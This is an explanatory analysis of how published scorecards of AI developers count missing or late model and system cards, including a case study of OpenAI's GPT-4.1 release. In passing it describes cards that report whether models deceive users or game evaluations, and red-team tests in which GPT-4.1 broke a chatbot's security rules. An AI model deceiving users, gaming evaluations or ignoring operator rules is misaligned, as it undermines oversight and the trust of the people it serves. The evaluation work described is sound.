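# Scoring missing and delayed model cards and system cards in ratings of AI developers

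## What model cards and system cards are, and who promised to publish them

A model card or system card is a public document in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, where it fails, how the developer tested it for safety and what safeguards it has. Developers of the most capable models usually publish one when they release a model, but some releases come without a card, some cards appear weeks late, and some contain too little for an outsider to judge the model. Research groups and advocacy organisations now rate AI developers in published scorecards. A rater who wants to deduct points for these lapses has to decide which releases should have had a card, when to start counting a delay, and whether a card published later cancels the penalty. Much of this depends on what the companies promised, and their promises are vaguer than critics tend to suggest.

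### From the model card to the system card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a much shorter document than today's model cards, a record of one or two pages to accompany every released machine-learning model. They were worried that models worked less well for some groups of people than for others. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and her later research with others found that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Users had discovered these kinds of faults only after the products were in use. The proposed card therefore centred on test results broken down by age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these.

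Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They filled in example cards for two models, one that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. They let developers tailor the sections and withhold proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that the training data section might be impossible to complete. Apart from requesting some minimal description of that data, they set no minimum for what counts as a model card, so a rater has to set one.

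A system card covers the whole product that people use, including the model and the filters, access rules and monitoring that the developer puts around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model released with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A card about the model alone would be the same for both, although the risks of giving people access to them differ. In practice the labels overlap. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, uses "system card" and "model card" as two names for one safety report. For scoring purposes, "card" can refer to either.

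Other documents are easily confused with model cards and system cards. A technical report is a research account of how a developer built a model and how well it performs, and it may include a chapter on safety. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out how the company will measure its models' risks, when a risk would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company will do to keep below that point, according to the UK government's May 2024 press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. A launch announcement is not a card either, even if it has a heading for safety and alignment, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* does. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gathered evidence on 16 companies, lists technical reports and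 model cards as separate items among resources for researchers and puts safety frameworks with product policies.

The framework and the card depend on each other. A framework sets thresholds for models that do not exist yet, and a card reports how one finished model measured against them. Without the card, an outsider would know the thresholds but not which models had crossed them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, ranks dangerous capabilities by level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), citing the system card, reported that OpenAI had rated both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, while only the larger one, Astra, reached "High" for AI self-improvement.

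### What a full card contains, and who reads it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a fair example of a full system card. It opens with a safety overview, a short account of data and training, and a section on OpenAI's internal use of the model. It then reports tests of how the model handles harmful requests, with separate results for users under 18. Other tests cover its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) and to prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads), its answers to health questions, and its rate of false statements.

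Pages 20 to 70 then cover alignment and monitorability, two subjects that were not in the 2018 proposal. Under alignment, OpenAI reports whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, and games or fakes its way through evaluations. Under monitorability, it reports how far people can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research, contributed tests. The assessment of dangerous capabilities under OpenAI's own framework starts only on page 71.

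Cards have grown longer accordingly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside reader's review of an earlier Anthropic card, gives that card's length as 319 pages. Cards also vary in form. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a free-standing card. The addendum has its own sections on robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment, so a rater who counted only free-standing cards would wrongly record an omission. The card a rater reads may also differ from the one published on release day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, includes a change log.

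Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for developers choosing a model to build on, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output. The most visible readers today are professionals or at least regular readers of cards. EconoTimes published its story on the GPT-6.2 ratings the day after the launch, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a section-by-section review three days later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) admits to skipping much material that looked as expected, but adds that it needs to be in the card in case something goes wrong. So a card both informs people deciding about a model now and serves as a record for people investigating it later. Lateness harms the first use more. A card that arrives six weeks after release still works as a record, but it can't help a company that had to decide in the first week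 whether to adopt the model.

### The White House commitments

A missing card counts as a lapse, and not merely as a disappointment, because the companies undertook to publish something of the kind. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

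- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those on dangerous capabilities so far as it can responsibly disclose them;
- significant limits in performance that bear on how people should use the model;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of the adversarial testing by which the company judged the model's fitness for deployment.

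The commitments don't use the terms "model card" or "system card". Whether a document fulfills the promise depends on whether it has these contents, not on whether it is called a model card or a technical report. The commitments also don't define "significant".

The scope clause limits the promise more. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, took this to exclude any system no more capable than GPT-4, and probably narrow-purpose systems as well. "Current" could mean the frontier as of July 2023 or the frontier when each new model is released. On the first reading, the commitments cover nearly every new flagship model. On the second, a developer that is always in second place could keep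 releasing models without owing a report on any of them.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The reporting duty stayed the same, but it applied to different models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) calls for reports on new models that surpass "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Unlike the July wording, this covers a model that beats its developer's previous best but trails rivals' models. However, "produced" is wider than "released", so a company that keeps a stronger model in-house could, on a literal reading, release a weaker one without a report. That is very unlikely to have been the intention in 2023, but leading developers now hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones.

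It is unclear which wording applies to the original seven companies. Wang and colleagues describe the September change as a modification of the commitments' scope, which suggests that the revised text applies to everyone. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the company's own copy of the commitments, contains the July clause. A rater could defend either reading, and the choice determines whether some releases required a report.

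The companies intend the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. President Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments. They think the main flaw in the commitments' design is that nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. Scorecards have since provided some of that monitoring.

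### Seoul, and the missing date

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with a similar provision on publicly reporting capabilities and limitations. Nolan and Kahn report that Google was among the companies that committed to it. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. xAI had not signed the White House text.

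The Seoul commitments are weaker on cards than critics sometimes assume. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as held by the policy archive AGORA, the signatories affirm a list of best practices, including public reporting on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This wording nearly repeats the heading of the sixth White House commitment but omits the sentence below it, which calls for a report on each significant release. In paragraph VII, the companies also promise "public transparency" about how they assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A developer that publishes no card can point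 to this exception, but it would struggle to argue that an entire card, including the model's known limitations, is too sensitive to publish.

The Seoul commitments are somewhat broader in scope than the July 2023 text. They define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so they cover a model that only matches those capabilities.

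Only one of these promises has a deadline. The Seoul signatories undertook to publish their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies, by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Neither the White House texts nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for the report on an individual model, whether before, on or after the day of release. Critics have tended to read the commitments as if they did. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies had failed to make their safety reporting "keep pace with their actual model releases", and he tied this failure to the 2023 commitments.

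His reading is a reasonable account of what the promises were for. The White House report is supposed to contain the tests a company used to judge its model fit to deploy, and the Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, so most of the material for a card should exist on release day. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted the card to accompany the model. But a company that publishes two months after release breaks no deadline stated in these commitments. A rater who penalises lateness is applying either their own standard or one from the laws that have since begun to set dates, and should say which.

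### How a scorecard works

A scorecard turns this kind of evidence into a number or a grade. The rater divides the subject into indicators, which are separately scored criteria, and sets an evidence cutoff, the date after which new information doesn't count. Some raters also examine only one flagship model per company, so a missing card for any other release doesn't affect the score. The rater then combines the indicator scores into a total using an aggregation rule. For example, Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them on public reporting, and scored each company on what it had itself disclosed by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents provided sufficient evidence, and 0 if they were inadequate or the search found none. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), Apple came last with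 13%, and the average was 53%. If all indicators are weighted equally, the seven on public reporting make up about 23% of the total score.

Three disputed releases in 2025 came after that cutoff and are good test cases for any scoring rule. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a card and still had not published one when Nolan and Kahn wrote about it on 9 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and declined to publish a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August.

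## How existing scorecards register a missing card

The larger scorecards of AI developers have no indicator for whether a company published a card. Raters treat the card as evidence on other questions, such as whether the company tested its model for dangerous capabilities. A missing card therefore lowers a score only if raters can't find that evidence elsewhere, and they can sometimes find it in a press release, a technical report or an older card. Lateness affects scores even less. Only *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores when a company disclosed its test results, using two indicators worth a total of two points out of 100.

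### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A+ to F, using 37 indicators across six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, it counted evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its staff compile grading sheets on each company, and outside experts from a panel of seven use them to award one letter grade per domain. Panelists don't score individual indicators and can weight them as they see fit. The institute averages the panelists' grades within each domain, then averages the six results to get the overall score.

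Cards matter mainly in the Risk Assessment domain, which covers how a company tested its current flagship model. The institute names model cards as its source for the indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations. Its staff summarised each company's tests, methods and conclusions on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, they recorded from the card that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts had probed the model for help with known weapons. Where they found no information, they wrote "Not Mentioned".

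A missing card would affect the domain's other five indicators to different degrees. It would probably lower the score most on elicitation (the techniques testers use to draw out everything a model can do), because that indicator concerns how clearly the company explains its methods. Panelists would also struggle to credit outside testing that no document described. But no company had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, so a missing card would lower scores little on those two indicators. The last indicator covers bug bounties, which are standing programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws, and a company can announce them without a card.

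A panelist who saw a missing card as a failure of openness would have no obvious place to mark it under Information Sharing. The domain's ten indicators cover subjects such as system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its deployed model), incident reporting and lobbying. One concerns the Seoul commitments, but the institute describes it as a measure of whether companies kept their pledge to develop safety frameworks.

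The weights are discretionary, so nobody can calculate exactly how much a missing card lowers a company's score, but the limits are easy to work out. The institute converts letters to numbers on the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F zero. Dropping one full letter in one domain lowers the overall score by 1.0 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Dropping a single step, such as from C+ to C, lowers it by about 0.05. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a C+ in Risk Assessment, worth 2.3, so an F there would lower each company's overall score by about 0.4.

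Readers are more likely to notice a deduction for a missing or late card if the company is close to a grade boundary. The institute appears to round down, since it gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ although a B- is worth 2.7. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, just above the 2.0 needed for a C. If the panel had marked it down one step in Risk Assessment over a late card, its overall grade would have fallen to C-. OpenAI, at 2.28, would have kept its C after the same deduction. (One passage in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but the results table gives it a C and marks this as a fall from the previous edition.) An F in Risk Assessment would have lowered Google DeepMind's score to about 1.6, a D+, but it would still have come third, because fourth-placed Meta scored 1.32.

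A single panelist has much less influence. If three panelists graded Risk Assessment and one took off a full letter for a missing card, the domain score would fall by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The Summer 2026 results suggest how panelists grade a company when they have almost nothing to read. For DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral's Large 3, the sheet has "Not Mentioned" under every type of dangerous capability, and all three companies received an F in Risk Assessment. So did Z.ai, whose technical report on GLM-5 includes a cybersecurity benchmark result but doesn't use it to assess risk. xAI, which had published a card for Grok 4.1, got a D-. A D- is worth 0.7 points in the domain and about 0.12 overall. To help it judge Chinese companies in context, the panel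 also had a summary of Chinese law, which has no binding national rule on assessing the risks of frontier models, but it still gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai an F.

Some of the companies that got an F may never have run the tests, so the gap between their grade and the leaders' C+ can't be read entirely as a penalty for failing to publish. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. A company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would probably get the same grade as one that never tested.

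A company without a card for its flagship model might still avoid an F. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the institute's staff drew heavily on that report when they filled in Google's entries. Companies can also describe their outside testing in the institute's 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies returned it this time, but xAI, for the first time since the index began, did not.

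The institute's summary of the panel's comments on Risk Assessment contains no complaint that a card was late. The closest comment is that Google DeepMind is "slightly behind on the granularity of its model-card reporting", which concerns detail, not timing. This criticism had no visible effect on the grade, since Google DeepMind has the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Points on a checklist

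A checklist makes it easier to trace how many points a developer loses for a missing card, because each indicator has a fixed value. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, each indicator is worth 3.3 points out of 100, so the seven on public reporting are worth 23.3. These seven follow the wording of the sixth commitment, from capabilities and limitations to adversarial testing.

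Few companies would lose all 23.3 points over a missing card, because Wang and colleagues accepted many other kinds of document as evidence. Adobe earned three of the seven points without reporting any safety evaluations. It earned the point for capabilities with a press release about its image generator, the point for limitations with a list of known problems, and the point for inappropriate uses with its user guidelines. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven, with three points from the Claude 3 card and four from a later addendum on Claude 3.5.

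Some points are harder to earn without a card. All 16 companies received the point for capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five received the point for safety evaluations and only five the point for adversarial testing. A card is hardest to replace on those two subjects and on societal risks, so a company without one would realistically lose about three indicators, or ten percentage points. That would have taken OpenAI from 83.3% to 73.3%, and from first place to a tie for third with Microsoft. Losing all five of the public-reporting points it held would have left OpenAI at 66.7%, level with Amazon and Meta.

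How a scorecard registers a missing card also depends on what evidence it accepts. Wang and colleagues excluded media reports, so they could not have used a news story about a missing card, like the one in *Fortune* about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could have registered the omission only as a zero on any question it left unanswered. The Future of Life Institute accepts reports from credible media, so its panelists could read about a missing card and take it into account.

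Wang and colleagues also chose to be lenient. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps, and for indicators about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship.

Their checklist still left a lot to judgment. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and each gave a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but companies satisfied about 53% of the indicators on average, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

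Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to vague commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published. Checking whether a document existed on a given date is usually simpler than judging whether its contents are sufficient, so an indicator that directly covered missing cards would probably have caused fewer disagreements than most of the 30 they used.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, has a longer checklist. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, covering topics from training data to how people use the finished model. The 18 indicators on model information, capabilities, risks and mitigations are the closest to the contents of a card, so 18 points is a reasonable upper limit on what a company could lose for a missing card.

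The actual loss would often be much smaller, because publishing a card doesn't earn many of these points. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists Google's answers for the index and the scores they received. Google cited the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in its answers on the model's basic properties, its architecture and the capabilities Google had optimised for in the later stages of training. It scored zero on all three, so it would have lost no points on these indicators if the card had never appeared. On basic properties, for instance, Google had given the types of input and output and a general description of the architecture, but not the model's size.

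In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI received no point for data acquisition methods, even though it quoted its o3 system card on where the training data came from. Google also got a zero on that indicator, partly because its use of "for example" left the scorers unsure whether its list was complete.

Companies can also earn points without a card by answering the index's questions directly. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. In 2024, companies disclosed new information in these reports on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A company that skipped the card but completed the report could regain a good part of the points it lost. The score of a company that did neither would depend on whatever the team could find. xAI did neither and scored 14 out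 of 100, tied for last place.

The table compares the possible losses as shares of each scorecard's full range. The share for the AI Safety Index is based on the assumption that a missing card affects only Risk Assessment.

| Scorecard | Largest loss from a missing card | Loss for lateness alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | 16.7% (A+ to F in one domain), or about 9% for a company that starts from a C+ | No fixed amount; each panelist decides |
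| White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | 23.3%, but more likely about 10% | None |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) | 18%, but less where the card would have earned few points | Up to 2% |

### Which scorecards measure timing

Wan and colleagues give two points for timing. A company earns the first if it evaluated its model's capabilities before release and disclosed the results "concurrent with release", and the second if it did the same for risks. The one-sentence definitions don't specify how many days "concurrent" allows. On this wording, a company can't earn either point by completing a transparency report months after release, though it can earn most of the other points that way.

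A company that publishes its card two months late would probably lose only the point for risks, out of 100 points in total. Companies have a commercial reason to publish capability results on launch day, and a launch post with benchmark scores would seem to satisfy the capabilities indicator without a card. They have no such reason to publish safety results early, so those results are more likely to come out with the card.

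Even that point applies only to a company's flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models that the team scored, including Gemini 2.5 for Google, o3 for OpenAI, Llama 4 for Meta and Grok 3 for xAI. Of the three disputed releases of 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro could affect its developer's score. OpenAI's decision not to publish a card for GPT-4.1 and xAI's delay with Grok 4 could not, however strictly the team applied the word "concurrent", because the index did not score those models.

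Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), which announced the results, noted that Google had been "significantly delayed" in publishing the Gemini card and that Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4. Both lapses are hard to see in the total scores. Google's score fell by six points from 2024, and Anthropic's fell by five.

Meta's score fell by 29 points, which is consistent with a missing technical report, but Mistral's fell by 37. The scores aren't comparable enough to show whether the missing report explains Meta's fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them stricter, so some of Meta's fall may reflect the new standards rather than a change in what the company disclosed.

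The Future of Life Institute collects some information about the order of testing and deployment, but not about when companies published their cards. Its panelists consider whether a company tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment. For several companies, the grading sheets also record whether the released model was the version that went through the final safety tests. Google, for example, changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after those tests but described the changes in its documentation. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished some of their work only after a period of broad internal use, which the institute's summary describes as a gap. A company could do well on all these points even if it published its card two months after release.

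The panelists' grading sheet on dangerous capabilities includes an extract from California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model. The institute supplied such extracts as background and specified that they were not a grading rubric. Panelists could penalise late publication on this basis, but the method did not require them to.

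The gap between editions makes lateness even harder to see. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), counted evidence up to 8 November 2025, so it left out Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The next cutoff came almost seven months later. If a company released a model in mid-November and published its card in April, the panel reviewing the evidence in June would find a card.

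Wang and colleagues don't score how promptly a document was published, so a card published on release day and one published six months later would have received the same score if both appeared before their cutoff. They do recommend more timely reporting, and suggest that companies could publish a progress report six months after making a set of commitments. That report would cover the commitments as a whole, so the proposal wouldn't set a date for each new model's card.

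### Lists and rankings that leave cards out of the score

A rater can also record a missing card without scoring it. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluated AI companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks, kept a list of broken commitments separate from its scores. This lets a rater describe a lapse and the company's explanation without deciding how many points it is worth, but readers who look only at the ranking won't see the lapse.

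The list is also out of date. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and last updated a companion site on companies' safety claims two weeks earlier. Neither covers the models released since then. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research for its Existential Safety domain, and adds newer research itself. It does not describe using the list of broken commitments in a similar way.

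SaferAI, another nonprofit, updated its ranking in July 2026, but it rates companies' safety frameworks, not the cards for individual models. A company with a detailed framework could therefore release its next model without a card and keep its rank. The Future of Life Institute adapted SaferAI's indicators for its own index's Safety Frameworks domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade. The index thus has a whole domain for companies' policies on testing models, but no separate indicator for the cards that report the results, which it covers in the same domain as bug bounties.

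The institute's July 2026 review of related work mentions no tracker that records the release dates of both models and their cards. A rater who wants to penalise lateness will probably have to compile those dates from launch announcements, the cards and press reports.

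## Which releases owe a card

Before compiling release dates, a rater has to decide which releases to include. Besides new flagship models, companies release smaller and cheaper versions, agents built on existing models, and updates that change how a chatbot behaves without changing its name. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the best test of which releases need a card, because OpenAI argued that the model didn't need one, rather than delaying or overlooking it.

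### The release of GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Willison noted in *GPT-4.1* (2025) that all three were at first available only through the API, which lets software developers build the models into their own products. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, covered coding, instruction following, long documents, images and price, but had no section on safety, and OpenAI published no card with the release. OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". The story, which AllSides excerpted, added that OpenAI did not seem to be planning a safety report.

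OpenAI later gave a fuller defence in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. A spokesperson cited the company's new policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, which applies to deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. The spokesperson also cited the 2023 White House commitments, whose model-specific promises cover only models above the industry frontier.

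With no card for GPT-4.1 available, SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested the model itself. Its researchers set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules, reusing the prompts from their earlier tests of GPT-4o, and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. They concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Part of the gap probably came from the old prompts, since OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions, and the researchers got better results with a new prompt. But that prompt took them four to five hours to write. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to upgrade because OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o.

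Other critics were less worried about the model than about OpenAI's conduct. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models (existing models given further training) need testing, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment to test them. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Mowshowitz found no mention of safety in anything OpenAI had said about the model. He thought it added very little risk, given what companies had already released, but he objected to the precedent of releasing a model without even one sentence saying that it had passed OpenAI's usual tests.

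On 14 May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. It also replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users, according to VentureBeat. Michelle Pokrass, who led OpenAI's post-training research, said the company had planned to offer the model only through the API, but users had asked for it in ChatGPT. Windows Central reported that OpenAI answered criticism of its safety processes by repeating that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The same day, OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores for its models, including GPT-4.1.

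OpenAI appears never to have published a card for GPT-4.1. ConductAtlas' *Model System Cards*, an outside record of OpenAI's safety page, lists cards for o3, o4-mini and several GPT-5 models but none for GPT-4.1, although it is not exhaustive. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the company would remove GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February, nine months after adding it. If the release required a card, a rater should record the card as omitted rather than late.

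### Was OpenAI right that it owed nothing?

OpenAI argues, in effect, that it owed no card for GPT-4.1 because a company owes one only for a frontier model and GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The conclusion follows from these two premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

The wording of OpenAI's promises mostly supports requiring cards only for frontier models. The White House text limits the reporting duty to them. Two months before GPT-4.1, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the company's practice as publishing system cards for "new frontier AI systems".

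That practice was broader than the word "frontier" suggests. The same update lists cards for DALL·E 3, GPT-4's vision capabilities, GPT-4o, o1, Sora and Operator. Vision gave an existing model a new type of input, and Operator was an agent that carried out tasks in a browser. Neither was plainly a model "overall more powerful" than everything else on the market. CyberScoop also reports that OpenAI had published safety reports with earlier fine-tuned models. In OpenAI's favour, the releases on its list either improved ability or added a new kind of input, output or action. GPT-4.1 fits that pattern less well, since its main novelty was handling very long inputs.

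The policy that OpenAI cited in its defence, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is harder to reconcile with the premise. It covers every frontier model that the company deploys externally, as well as some agents, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In it, OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments" but does not define "major". OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to API customers as a replacement for GPT-4.5 and later gave GPT-4.1 mini to every ChatGPT user, so this was a major deployment in any ordinary sense.

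OpenAI could reply that it only has to publish results when the framework requires tests. A footnote in the framework supports this reply. Under it, a model fine-tuned or distilled from one that fell short of the "High" risk level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have risen significantly. The dates support the reply less, because OpenAI was defending the API launch with a version of the framework dated 15 April 2025, a day after the launch. That version was in force by the time GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT.

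Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on the test. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published at launch:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Aider polyglot, whole-file format (coding exercises) | 51.6% | 30.7% | not given | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
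| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 beat every other OpenAI model in the comparison. (The launch post gives its lead over GPT-4.5 as 26.6 points, but the scores in the post's table differ by 16.6.) It could accept a million tokens, or word fragments, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, and it set a record of 72.0% on a test of questions about long videos. But it was well behind o1 and o3-mini in science and mathematics, and it also trailed them on the Aider coding exercises. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, it scored 38.3%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9%. OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, two days after GPT-4.1.

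So GPT-4.1 was not "overall more powerful" than the frontier, and OpenAI's second premise is true under the 2023 definition. It would be false if "frontier" included any model that was its developer's best at a skill with obvious potential for misuse, such as coding. OpenAI's spokesperson played down the model's importance, but the company told developers in its launch post that GPT-4.1 matched or improved on GPT-4.5 in many key capabilities, and gave them three months to switch.

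The premise that only frontier models require cards is the weaker of the two, and OpenAI's later conduct gives the best reason to reject it. By late 2026, the recent cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site included an addendum for an October update to GPT-6 Luna and a card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The classifier is clearly not a frontier model. But OpenAI's practice of publishing such cards is not a commitment to do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers only models that meet certain legal definitions, and it allows OpenAI to publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". A rater can reasonably hold that GPT-4.1 should have had a card, but it would be unfair to record the omission as a clear breach of OpenAI's commitments.

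### Four possible rules

The broadest rule is to expect a card for every public release. A rater can apply it from launch announcements alone, without judging how capable each model is, and it would have flagged the missing card for GPT-4.1. It would also require paperwork for minor models, so the requirement should be proportionate. One card could have covered GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, just as o3 and o4-mini share one. The rater also has to define "release". OpenAI said that it had already worked many of GPT-4.1's improvements into the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A rule limited to newly named models would reward companies for releasing improvements under an existing name.

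A rater could instead require a card only when a model beats its developer's previous best, as in the September 2023 version of the White House commitments. Whether a developer owed a card could then depend on the choice of test. OpenAI would have owed one for GPT-4.1 if the rater used SWE-bench Verified but not if it used GPQA Diamond, so the rater would have to choose a measure of overall ability in advance. The rule also exempts models whose main attraction is price. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 mini matched or exceeded GPT-4o on tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost, and *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* points out that cheaper and faster models can create what are effectively new risks by making some harmful uses practical or profitable for the first time.

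If the main concern is catastrophic misuse, the natural rule is to require a card for any release that raises a risk the company tracks under its own framework. In 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. GPT-4.1 would probably not have needed a card under this rule, because it was weaker than o3, and according to OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, neither of those models reached "High" in any of the three categories. But outsiders could infer this only because OpenAI had published a card for o3.

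This is a general problem with the tracked-risk rule, because a rater can't tell whether a release raised a risk without the results that the card would contain. The rule can work only if companies publish at least their conclusion for every release, even if it is as short as the sentence that Mowshowitz missed. The rule would also ignore less severe harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A customer-service bot that disregards its operator's rules, as in SplxAI's tests, falls far below that threshold.

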